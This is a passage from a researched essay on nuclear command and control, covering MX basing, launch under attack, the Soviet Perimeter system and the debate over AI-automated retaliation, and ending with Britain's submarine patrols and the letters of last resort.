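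Hiding the missiles conflicted with arms control, which required the United States to show that it had no more of them than it declared. It planned to block each cluster's entrance with an earth mound that would take at least a day to move, and to fit shelters with roof doors that it could open for Soviet satellites. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the 1981 study, also describes a dispute over SALT II, a treaty that both countries had signed but not ratified. The treaty banned new fixed missile launchers. Soviet negotiators considered every shelter to be one, but the United States held that a shelter could not launch anything without the equipment that travelled with the missile.

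### Submarines, aircraft and missile defence

The Office of Technology Assessment found five feasible options that offered a reasonable prospect of survival, but all had serious risks, high costs or other major drawbacks. Only one of them, launching under attack, was likely to protect MX well before 1990.

| Option | What would survive | Command needs | Time to decide | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
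| Multiple shelters | About half the missiles against 2,700 warheads; fewer if the Soviet force grew | Buried cables, then radio from aircraft | Up to months | Thousands of shelters, with more to match Soviet warheads |
| Shelters with missile defence | More than shelters alone, if the defence worked | A very fast order to activate the defence | Minutes for the defence, up to months for retaliation | Shelters plus radars and interceptors |
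| Small submarines | Nearly all those at sea | Low-frequency radio, from aircraft if ground stations were lost | As long as they could stay at sea | 51 submarines and extra shipyards |
| Aircraft | Those that took off in time | Prompt warning and two-way links to every aircraft | A few hours without refuelling | A fleet on high alert and airfields for it to use afterwards |
| Launch under attack | All the missiles, if the order came in time | Sensors and links that work during the attack | Minutes | Mainly warning and communications |

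Small submarines offered leaders the most time to decide. *Small Submarine Basing of MX* describes a fleet of diesel-electric boats, each carrying four missiles in steel capsules strapped to the outside of the hull. At any moment, 28 boats would be at sea with 112 missiles. More accurate Soviet missiles would not endanger the boats, and a larger number of missiles would do so only if the Soviet Union could find the boats. The office's analysts reported an argument that a force nobody could target would encourage leaders on both sides to wait and see in a crisis.

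But a breakthrough in submarine detection might expose both the new submarines and the existing ones, though the analysts knew of no such threat. Some strategists wanted the missiles on American soil, so that a Soviet leader could not threaten them without threatening the country itself. Service interests also mattered, because the Air Force would lose its missile to the Navy, and some people thought the Navy feared that the small submarines would compete with its large new Trident. The first small submarines would probably not have been ready until 1990.

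Basing the MX on aircraft would have protected it the way the bombers had been protected. The aircraft would take off on warning with the missiles aboard, and a false alarm would lead to little more than a flight. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, reportedly wanted to start with existing C-5 transports and later build an aircraft that could stay up for days. Without that new aircraft, the president would have only a few hours before the force needed to land, and the attack might have destroyed the airfields.

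Missile defence would also have required a fast decision, though this was less obvious. The proposed system would hide radars and nuclear-armed interceptors in some of the shelters. They would have to break out through the roof and open fire within minutes, so either the president would have to authorise nuclear explosions over American territory almost at once, or officers would need that authority beforehand. Breaking out by mistake would wreck their shelters. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also banned such a defence everywhere except around one missile field in North Dakota.

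### What the analysts concluded about launching under attack

For launch under attack, the missiles would stay in silos, and their survival would depend on warning sensors and communications, which the analysts thought engineers could supply. According to *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, another chapter of the study, a mixture of sensors and links to airborne command posts would be extremely difficult for the Soviet Union to disrupt. Trying to do so would take time and would itself be provocative.

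However, they would not say that the whole arrangement would work, because technology alone could not answer three questions. The first was whether information from distant sensors would ever be good enough for so grave a decision. The second was whether any procedure could guarantee that leaders would decide in time. The third was whether anyone could put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophic mistake when people and machines interacted under such pressure.

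In the 1970s, analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas called the chance of two different warning systems giving matching false alarms "infinitesimal", according to the National Security Archive. But the false alarm of November 1979 came from the warning computers and could happen without any sensor failing.

The second question had troubled the Pentagon in 1978. If communications with the president failed, someone would have to transfer authority within minutes to a successor who was alive, reachable and fully briefed. The president and every likely successor would need to know the warning system thoroughly. Basing missiles on submarines or in shelters would also require a chain of succession, but there would be hours to carry out the transfer.

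One large practical advantage of launching under attack was that the United States could already attempt it. Medalia judged that the only other measure that could protect land-based missiles in the near term was a "dust defence", in which the United States would set off buried nuclear bombs near its silos to throw debris into the path of incoming warheads.

### How launch under attack entered the war plan

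Officials had been moving towards launch under attack for years without wanting to announce it. In 1975 RAND analysts recommended developing the ability to do it, for its deterrent value, but not declaring it as policy because the public would object. The Air Force then proposed a demonstration in which a Minuteman would launch from California in response to a satellite warning, but the deputy defense secretary cancelled it.

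At a White House meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, who ran the government's arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" and "dangerous". Henry Kissinger replied that the government could make sure no missile was launched without presidential authority. That would not prevent a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw some benefit in appearing irrational to the Soviet Union on this point.

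Since 1970, Harold Brown had distinguished between being able to launch on warning and adopting it as a doctrine. The ability would make an attack on the silos look risky while leaving a president free not to use it. Richard Garwin, a physicist and government science adviser, also thought launch under attack could strengthen deterrence. He favored hiding missiles as well, and was a leading advocate of the small submarines.

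Once in office, Brown ordered a review of nuclear targeting. The review raised concerns about accidental war and about forcing a president to "use or lose" the missiles when other choices existed. It still recommended a special launch-under-attack option that would use only land-based missiles to strike a broad range of military and command targets, while trying to limit civilian deaths. Brown's guidance described launch under attack as an interim measure that could not replace work on making the missiles less vulnerable. The option was to be ready in 1981 or 1982.

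On 1 October 1979, less than a month after Carter announced the shelters, a launch-on-warning option using only Minuteman missiles took effect in the war plan. William Odom wrote his memo against it that autumn. Besides distrusting the warning system, he objected that the option covered only empty silos and some conventional military targets, not the broad range the review had recommended. Even this limited strike might provoke a major Soviet response. If the president then ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first wave could destroy many of the American warheads in the second. Odom asked his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have Brown cancel the option, but the memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

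Brown and Odom were partly addressing different questions. Brown was concerned with deterrence, which works before a war and hardly depends on where the American missiles would go. Odom thought a president would gain very little by actually giving the order. Both could be right if the option was useful mainly as a deterrent. But rehearsing it for years also made it easier to carry out. Planners later added bombers and submarine missiles to the option, turning a limited strike into a major one.

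Iklé made his case publicly in June 1980, a few weeks after the faulty computer chip had caused another false alarm. He warned in the *Washington Post* of a growing risk of accidental war. Within a year he was a senior official in Reagan's Pentagon.

In mid-1981, early in the new administration, a Pentagon report put the chance that the command system could assure a launch under attack at "extremely low", even with American forces already on high alert. The plan included the option, but a Soviet attack that began with submarine missiles would probably have prevented its use. The Congressional Budget Office (1981) examined whether to upgrade the command system to respond faster or to keep working after an attack, which was much the same choice that Congress faced with the missiles.

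Reagan's 1981 directive treated weapons differently depending on whether leaders could recall them. Bombers, which could be recalled, had to be ready to take off as soon as warning came, while the policy for missiles was deliberately ambiguous. In his 1980 directive, Carter had asked for prepared options to launch vulnerable missiles, so Reagan's refusal to rely on launch on warning sounded more restrained, but his directive left the existing option in place. The ambiguity also gave both Iklé's side and Brown's something they wanted, which may be why it lasted.

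### The Scowcroft Commission

By then the shelters had few supporters. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* (1981) describes how the left attacked their cost and the missile itself, which many thought destabilising, while the right attacked a design that seemed to exist to satisfy SALT. The Air Force promised to close only 33 square miles to the public, but the project would have spread across much of the Great Basin, and many residents feared for their water and land. The Mormon Church publicly opposed it in May 1981. Two Republican senators from the region, Jake Garn of Utah and Reagan's friend Paul Laxalt of Nevada, questioned whether 4,600 shelters would be enough and whether the missiles' locations would stay secret.

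Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981 and proposed putting the first missiles in existing silos while the Pentagon looked for something better. Congress objected. His next plan, known as Dense Pack, would have placed 100 missiles in very strong silos so close together that the first Soviet explosions would destroy the warheads arriving after them. Congress refused to pay for production in December 1982. Reagan then appointed a commission under Scowcroft, which reported in April 1983.

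The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos after all. It argued that officials had been wrong to judge the silos in isolation, because the Soviet Union would also have to destroy the American bombers. If the Soviet Union launched its submarine and land-based missiles at the same moment, the submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases about 15 minutes before the land-based missiles reached the silos. The president could then fire the American land-based missiles knowing that nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil, which the commission distinguished from launching on warning. If the Soviet Union delayed its submarine missiles so that all the missiles landed together, most of the alert bombers would escape.

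This was a good reply to the fear of a clean disarming strike. Like the earlier bomb alarm, it reduced the danger of a false alarm by waiting for explosions. But it assumed someone could give an order during that quarter of an hour. In its 1981 report, the Pentagon had expected the first submarine missiles to hit the command system too.

The commission also suggested a small missile with one warhead, later nicknamed Midgetman, and arms control that counted warheads instead of launchers. As with the shelters, the reasoning was that an attacker gains little by using one or two warheads to destroy one. Two warheads could destroy all ten on an MX in an ordinary silo, which by that standard made it the worst arrangement available. The commission accepted it anyway, partly to threaten hardened Soviet targets and to show that the United States could carry out a decision after years of argument.

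Congress agreed in May 1983 but later limited the force to 50 missiles, which entered service between 1986 and 1988. The government cancelled Midgetman in 1992, after the Cold War. American land-based missiles are still in silos.

Hiding MX required land, a lot of money, a new interpretation of one treaty or changes to another, and the cooperation of people who would live among the shelters. Congress had to vote on it every year, and the benefits would not have come until about 1990. Launch under attack required some sensors and radios that the armed forces wanted anyway, and a few lines in a secret plan. McNamara had once said that he would rather buy 10,000 missiles than launch on warning. His successors declined to pay for something similar, and the submarines made that choice much safer than it would have been in 1960.

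MX gave Soviet leaders reason to worry about their own warning time. Three-quarters of their strategic warheads were on land-based missiles, many of them in fixed silos of the kind MX could destroy. During the Carter years, American intelligence reported that as much as 70 per cent of the Soviet land-based missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

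## The Soviet Perimeter system and proposals for automatic retaliation

Soviet planners had settled on riding out an attack and retaliating afterwards as their main strategy, although missiles that can be ready in three minutes would suit launch on warning. In the late 1960s the government appointed a commission to end a dispute between rival design bureaus over which missiles to build. The commission recommended the ride-out strategy, which meant putting missiles in hardened silos, according to the Russian-forces specialist Pavel Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*.

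Soviet planners also considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most of the silos, so the Soviet Union had little to lose by waiting. Launching early would also have been very hard, because the country had no equivalent of the American radars in Greenland and Britain and its radars would detect incoming missiles late. Satellites could later confirm an attack independently, but Podvig argues that they did not give Soviet leaders significantly more time.

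The weak point was getting a decision to the missiles, the third of Wohlstetter's six hurdles. The Soviet Union addressed this partly with the system now usually called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand.

### How the order would reach the missiles

In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig describes the steps that would change this:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and grades it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
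2. The duty officer at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, calls the political and military leaders. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals. This makes it possible to transmit a launch order, but launches nothing.
3. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders order a launch, or decide against it. They might have ignored a single explosion as an accident.
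5. If there have been explosions and a reserve command post has lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's main post, the reserve post can issue the order itself.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only one way of delivering the launch order. Its command rockets fly across the country broadcasting the order by radio, and any missile that has survived in its silo launches without its crew doing anything. Podvig (2026) explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that later versions can also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Most writers use the name for the whole arrangement, including the reserve posts and their sensors, which causes some of the disagreement about how automatic Perimeter is.

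On 13 November 1984, American intelligence saw two Soviet missiles take off 40 minutes apart but did not at first understand the test. The American analyst Bruce Blair later reconstructed it after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff sent a message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, which transmitted a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which took off for a target area in Kamchatka.

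Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to a 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel who had the job of making it work.

### How much was automatic

Everyone who has described the system in detail agrees that senior people must activate it in advance, but they disagree about what happens next. In Blair's account, a small team at the radio station carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and electronic devices do the rest automatically. They register the explosions and the loss of contact, put together a launch order with its codes, and transmit it. RAND similarly calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders.

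The journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives the people in the bunker a larger role. In his account, which relies heavily on Yarynich, the system transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty, and that person can still refuse. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, and Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

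Podvig has long argued that the Soviet Union never built a fully automatic doomsday machine. During the design phase, planners considered letting the command rockets launch by themselves if nobody stopped the sequence within a set time. They dropped the idea because they might be unable to halt the sequence, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). A 1985 Communist Party document shows that someone proposed an automatic mode again. Leaders would switch it on in a "threatening period" and tell the adversary that they had done so. The document contains a complaint that the proposal was not getting enough attention, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated this way.

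Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026) used procurement records to show that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable, and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers, for a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. The Insider reports that Victor Khalin, a retired general who took part in the work, wrote in 2026 that the site had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

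Podvig accepts that the upgrade is real but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever switched the bunker off. A unit history on a poster at the site supports him. He also says that the automatic capability existed in the 1980s. This seems to conflict with his 2006 statement that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", but he was probably referring only to the rockets in 2006 and to the whole command system in 2026. The evidence best supports the view that an automatic mode was technically possible and that Soviet leaders did not use it. Whether Russian leaders would use it now is unknown.

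Podvig doubts that the difference matters much at a reserve command post, because an officer deep in a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on is doing what a wire could do. He worries more about the beginning of the process, where computers already assess the warning data and leaders must decide whether to send the preliminary command. People can catch mistakes there. Yarynich described how the missile forces' command centre once sent a preliminary command in error. Only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others realised it was a mistake. This is reassuring about accidents, but some divisions might also have dismissed a real command.

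### A machine for letting leaders wait

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces a passage in which Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's interviewees, say that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet leadership. If retaliation was certain, an eager general or politician would have less reason to launch early in a crisis. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

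Suppose a Soviet leader believed that an American strike on Moscow would prevent any retaliation, and considered this as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Under the rule from the first section, the threshold for launching would be 50 per cent. If a reserve post would retaliate nine times out of ten, the expected loss from waiting would fall to a tenth of what it was. The threshold would then rise to 91 per cent, so a leader who was 60 per cent sure that an attack was under way should wait.

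Yarynich's doubt about pushing the button affects the threshold, which would be 67 per cent if the duty crew would launch only half the time. An officer who is free to refuse makes a wrongful retaliation less likely, but also makes leaders less confident that they can safely wait. This may be why some Soviet officials wanted an automatic mode.

The two men were speaking more than twenty years later about a system that one of them had helped to build, so they had reason to describe it kindly. But the way the system worked supports their account. Leaders could respond to an alarm by giving the preliminary command instead of launching missiles, and the reserve posts meant that the leaders' deaths would not prevent a reply. Whatever the original motive, this automation made it more practical to ride out an attack, much as hardened silos did.

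The false alarm of 1983 was probably less dangerous than most accounts suggest. If Stanislav Petrov had reported the attack as real, the leaders might have sent a preliminary command. Under the normal procedure Podvig describes, they would then have waited for explosions before retaliating, and there would have been none.

But the signs of an attack might not be independent. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could both set off the sensors and cut contact with the leadership. In peacetime the reserve post would still lack the preliminary command. Under the 1985 proposal, leaders would have sent that command at the start of a crisis, and one explosion would then have been enough to start a nuclear war. RAND treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war between Russia and the United States.

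The Soviet Union never tried to explain Perimeter to the Americans. This secrecy did not matter if the aim was to calm Soviet leaders, but it kept Perimeter from deterring an attack on Moscow, because American planners had not heard of the system. They also continued to assume that Soviet leaders might fire at the first alarm.

Machines are only one way to arrange for retaliation after the leaders are dead. Blair points out that the United States had its own version, "with less technical gadgetry," in which some military commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Britain puts sealed orders aboard its submarines, and North Korean law calls for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers the command system.

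### Russian launch on warning and mobile missiles

In the early 1980s, as the United States was preparing to deploy the accurate MX missile, the Soviet Union began to shorten the time it would wait before retaliating. It adopted what Podvig calls "launch from under attack". Leaders would still need to detect nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, but missiles could take off while other American warheads were on their way. This is slower than the similarly named American option, which allows a launch before anything has exploded, and closer to the Scowcroft Commission's idea of firing between the first and second waves. The Soviet option required a huge hardening programme so that a missile could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos.

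True launch on warning was also technically possible, but it is unclear whether Moscow would rely on it. The retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin (2015) sees "absolutely no reason" to believe that current strategies have dropped any of the three Cold War types of strike: a first strike, launch on warning and retaliation. Official doctrine now supports this view. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the government widened this to include a massive launch of aircraft and other aerospace weapons.

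Podvig agrees that these passages clearly allow a launch based on warning alone. He thinks they may be there mainly to make an attacker less certain, because the geography that made launch on warning so risky for the Soviet Union has not changed. Russia's sensors may also have got worse. Podvig reported in *Russian Nuclear Forces* in December 2025 that only one early-warning satellite appeared to be working, though he later wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet". He makes the stronger case about what Russia would prefer to do, but Dvorkin's view is safer for an American planner, who cannot count on Russian leaders following their usual procedure in a crisis.

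The Soviet Union had also deployed mobile missiles, a step the United States was unwilling to take with MX. Large trucks carried them through the forests, so an attacker could not aim at a fixed point. One document suggests that Soviet planners expected only about 15 per cent of these launchers to survive an attack. They still thought the survivors could destroy 80 targets in the United States, which they considered enough.

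This is a much lower standard than the American one, since the Pentagon also wanted its land-based missiles to destroy Soviet weapons quickly. Soviet strategic forces only had to retaliate against a fairly small set of targets, so Podvig says they were not under pressure to "use them or lose them". Russia has roughly 200 mobile launchers today. If 15 per cent survived, about 30 would be left, most of them probably carrying three warheads each.

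Command rockets and mobile missiles complement each other, because a launcher hidden in a forest still needs to receive an order. Russia has kept investing in both. Podvig's website, *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, recorded a test of a new command rocket called Sirena-M in June 2022 and the deployment of new command rockets two months later.

### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States should consider a system of its own. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave much less time to detect and respond to an attack, and they worried that an enemy might therefore hope to cripple the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. To keep its deterrent credible, they wrote, the United States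 might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*).

The problem they described is real and predates the weapons they listed. In 1981 the Pentagon concluded that a submarine attack on command sites could leave a president no time to respond. If nobody can decide during an attack, someone has to decide before or after it. An automated system carries out a decision that leaders made beforehand, in calmer conditions. An enemy who knew of the system would gain nothing by killing the president, and if its existence deterred an attack, it would never have to launch anything.

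If the system's trigger were nuclear explosions and the loss of every authorised leader, as Perimeter's is, a living president could still ride out an attack. If the trigger were a sensor report of incoming missiles, the system would be launch on warning with no president or duty officer who might doubt the report. Only the second kind makes up for short warning time by acting quickly. The first needs sensors, computers and transmitters that still work after the attack, and engineers who can build those can probably also build communications that would let a surviving official make the decision.

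The strongest reply is that the United States can deal with decapitation without automating its response. Its submarines, if they stay hidden, would survive the weapons Lowther and McGiffin feared. It also needs a dependable way to get an order to them, which aircraft, reserve command posts and a clear line of succession can provide.

Other objections to automatic retaliation concern the risk of mistakes. Schwartz and Horowitz, who set out both sides of the debate, describe a Soviet computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. An AI system trained on simulated attacks could be wrong in a similar way, because the simulations would depend on what their designers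 imagined an attack would look like.

Hacking is another danger, because automating a nuclear command system would give an enemy more to gain from breaking into it. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, many teams that could hack the enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack.

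Most people who favour using AI in nuclear forces do not endorse automatic retaliation. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could improve early warning and decision-making, but that accountable humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A defender of automation could answer that leaders would switch the system on only in a severe crisis. That would reduce the time in which it could go wrong, but a false alarm would be hardest to recognise during such a crisis.

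### Automated threats and British politicians

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for retaliation, but a state could also use it for blackmail. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching unless someone had programmed it to take that into account. Leaders who hand the decision to a machine may therefore seem more likely to carry out the threat, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

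Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea on British citizens and members of Parliament. Everyone read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read that Putin explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. In some versions, people would carry out the threat. In others, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect NATO's action, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

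The first sample, in September 2023, had 800 citizens. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and was given milder wording, which left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024 the researchers used the milder wording again with 117 members of Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order.

| Average answers of the 117 members of Parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat, people in control | Explicit threat, automated |
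|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO acts | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to NATO using missiles or strike aircraft (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses one by mistake | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Members of Parliament were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated, although they did not find it significantly more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that automation did significantly increase the public's belief in the threat, by just over 13 points. Their 2025 paper gives this increase as 12.3 points for the first public sample, and uses "over 13" for the increase in fear of an accidental launch.

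The politicians became more willing to back down but no more convinced that Russia would attack, which is odd. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The effect may also be partly noise, since nine per cent of 117 is ten or eleven people, and automation had no statistically significant effect on willingness to back down in the second public sample.

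The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the machine exists and is switched on. A real government would be reluctant to show its software to an enemy and would have good reason to bluff. Even so, the results suggest that automation could appeal even to a state whose forces are safe. Horowitz's hypothesis that confidence in retaliation discourages risky automation does not cover this motive.

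Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, which they call "the surest way to avoid getting caught in an automated threat trap", "at least for defensive purposes". A state that does not fear losing its leadership in a first strike has less need for automatic retaliation. The remedy looks weaker against blackmail, since Britain already has submarines that could retaliate, and some of its politicians were still more willing to give way when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz also want NATO to rehearse its response to automated threats. They want governments to announce in advance that they would punish any state that built such a system, for example with sanctions.

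### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. Russia, which has the best-known semi-automatic system, is not on Schwartz and Horowitz's list of states that have made such commitments.

The American and Chinese understanding is still informal. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz called for a legally binding agreement that would include more nuclear-armed states and require each to put the ban into domestic law. They admit that checking compliance would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, but think a state would face greater consequences for cheating if it had made a public promise.

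Biden and Xi's statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but has little bearing on the software used to warn leaders of an attack, the stage that worries Podvig most. A state could also keep the promise with a system like Perimeter, as long as a person in the bunker had to trigger the launch.

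## Britain's submarines and the letters of last resort

One attack on London could kill everyone in Britain with the authority to retaliate. The same problem led Soviet engineers to build Perimeter. Britain's solution is a handwritten letter from the prime minister, locked in a safe on a submarine. If the government is gone, the submarine's captain opens the letter to learn what the prime minister wanted done.

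The Royal Navy has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times since April 1969, a practice called continuous at-sea deterrence. The first boats carried American Polaris missiles. Four Vanguard-class submarines now carry the American Trident, which has a range of about 12,000 kilometres. *United Kingdom* (Gower 2019), by a retired rear admiral who was the defence ministry's senior official for nuclear command, gives a submarine's usual load as eight missiles and at most 40 warheads. The government stopped publishing these numbers in 2021.

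Britain has no land-based nuclear missiles, so it has very little to gain by launching on warning. An attack on London and the submarine base at Faslane, in Scotland, would not damage a submarine hidden in the Atlantic, and its missiles would be just as usable a week later. Waiting also gives up little chance of limiting the damage to Britain, because forty warheads could not disarm Russia.

### Several days' notice to fire

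British submarines on patrol are "at several days' notice to fire", according to the UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021*, and have not aimed their missiles at any country since 1994. American submarines can launch in minutes. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks nuclear arsenals, points out that a British crew could load target coordinates in moments. The delay is therefore a policy on crew readiness, which a prime minister can change. The boats were at high readiness during the Cold War, and Gower reports that each crew still practises this for part of its patrol. The government's 2025 public guide, *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, omits the phrase about several days, though the policy may not have changed.

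A prime minister can shorten a submarine's notice to fire without provoking the kind of protest that American bomber flights did, because nobody outside would see the crew getting ready.

Britain keeps a submarine at sea every day to protect its missiles, even though they are days away from firing. Fenwick (2018), in *(Dis)Continuous Deterrence*, suggests that Britain would have many more options than officials admit if it could tolerate a gap in the patrols. The government replies in *The UK's nuclear deterrent: the facts* that sending a submarine out only in a crisis would cost about the same and protect the country far less. The point about protection is convincing, because a boat in port is an easy target and its departure during a crisis could look like preparation for war. The claim about cost is true only if Britain would still keep four boats and their crews ready to go.

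### Why it takes four boats

When the Vanguard class entered service in the 1990s, the navy planned on three-month patrols. According to Forces News, one boat was meant to be on patrol and one preparing to go, while the other two were just back, under maintenance or in a long refit.

Some arithmetic explains the number. Suppose n boats take turns, and each needs m days in port between patrols. While one is in port, the other n − 1 must cover for it, so each patrol has to last at least:

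m / (n − 1)

If m, the time a boat needs between patrols, is 180 days, three boats can keep one always on patrol with patrols of 90 days. Two boats would need patrols of 180 days, and one boat cannot do it. The fourth boat allows for refits, which take years. A fleet of three would be down to two during every refit, and a single breakdown could then end continuous patrols.

Patrols have lengthened much as this formula would predict for a fleet that is short of boats.

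| Patrol | Length |
|---|---|
| Polaris submarines | Rarely much more than two months |
| Vanguard class, as planned | About 90 days |
| HMS *Vengeance*, around 2018 | 131 days |
| HMS *Vengeance*, with its other crew | 142 days |
| HMS *Vanguard*, to March 2025 | 204 days |
| HMS *Vanguard*, to April 2026 | 205 days |
| HMS *Vengeance*, to November 2026 | 217 days |

The Polaris figure comes from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *Under pressure Starmer welcomes nuclear sub from longest ever patrol*. Zane Utley, a former chef on *Vengeance*, gave the figures for 2018 and the following patrol in Forces News' *Are record-breaking patrols pushing Royal Navy submarine crews to breaking point?* (2026).

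Most of the trouble comes from maintenance. *Vanguard*'s refit overran by four years, according to UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain's record-breaking submarine patrols*, and delayed work on *Victorious*, which was in dry dock in May 2025 for a £560 million overhaul. Nuclear engineers are scarce, and extra docking space at Faslane is not due until the early 2030s. The head of the navy launched a recovery plan in January 2026. Even so, *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that *Vengeance* had to stay out at least a week longer than planned that autumn because the boat due to relieve it developed a fault and returned to base.

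Much of the strain falls on the crews. Relatives can send them one very short message a week, and the crews cannot reply. Utley says the freezers hold 90 days' food, and he expects some of his former colleagues to develop serious mental health problems. Experienced people leave after such patrols, which makes the next refit harder to staff. William Alberque, an analyst at the Pacific Forum, thinks Britain needs at least one more boat.

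The replacement fleet will also have four submarines. In 2010 the government put off the main decision for five years, which saved about £750 million at the time but cost billions later. The first new submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*, should enter service in the early 2030s, though ministers will not give a date. The oldest Vanguard boat is already 33 and will be nearly 40 by then. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced £8.4 billion for the new submarines. According to the Royal Navy's *£8.4bn injection into Dreadnoughts to carry nuclear deterrent programme into 2030s* (2026), this covers *Dreadnought*'s entry into service but takes the second boat only as far as the start of its sea trials. The old submarines will therefore have to share the patrols for some time after *Dreadnought* arrives, and any further delay will keep them in service longer.

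### If London is destroyed

Only the prime minister can authorise a launch. In a crisis, he or she can name deputies to take over that decision if the prime minister dies. The armed forces explain what is technically possible but, by Gower's account, have no formal role in advising whether to fire.

The order to launch would normally start from a bunker deep under the defence ministry, or from one of several other secure sites. It names a set of targets and a launch time. Two people handle it at every stage, and it goes out by several radio routes, at least one of which should work after a devastating attack. On board, two officers other than the captain check that it is genuine. A cancellation might not reach the submarine before it fired, so officials would advise a prime minister with any doubt to delay the order until the last safe moment.

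The letter applies if the prime minister and the deputies are dead, or if the attack has destroyed so much of the communications system that no order can get through. The captain must first establish that one of these has happened. The procedure is secret, but Gower describes it as exhaustive, with many stages that take considerable time. The most famous check, which the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2026) also calls the most curious, is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting on long wave. According to *Letters of last resort*, captains of the Polaris boats first had to open a separate letter from the fleet's commander, which set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's. Accounts of the Trident boats do not mention a commander's letter.

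A submarine on patrol does not transmit, because a signal could give away its position, but its crew can keep listening. If Radio 4 has gone silent because of a broken transmitter, engineers will probably repair it within days, and other stations will still be on the air. A British captain could therefore take weeks to tell a broken transmitter from an attack, while an American president would have minutes to rule out a computer fault.

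Each prime minister writes the same letter by hand to all four captains after a briefing from Cabinet Office staff. The navy locks each copy in a safe inside another safe, and destroys it unopened when that prime minister leaves office. Most accounts give four possible instructions:

- retaliate;
- do not retaliate;
- use your own judgement;
- put the submarine under the command of an ally, usually said to be the United States or Australia.

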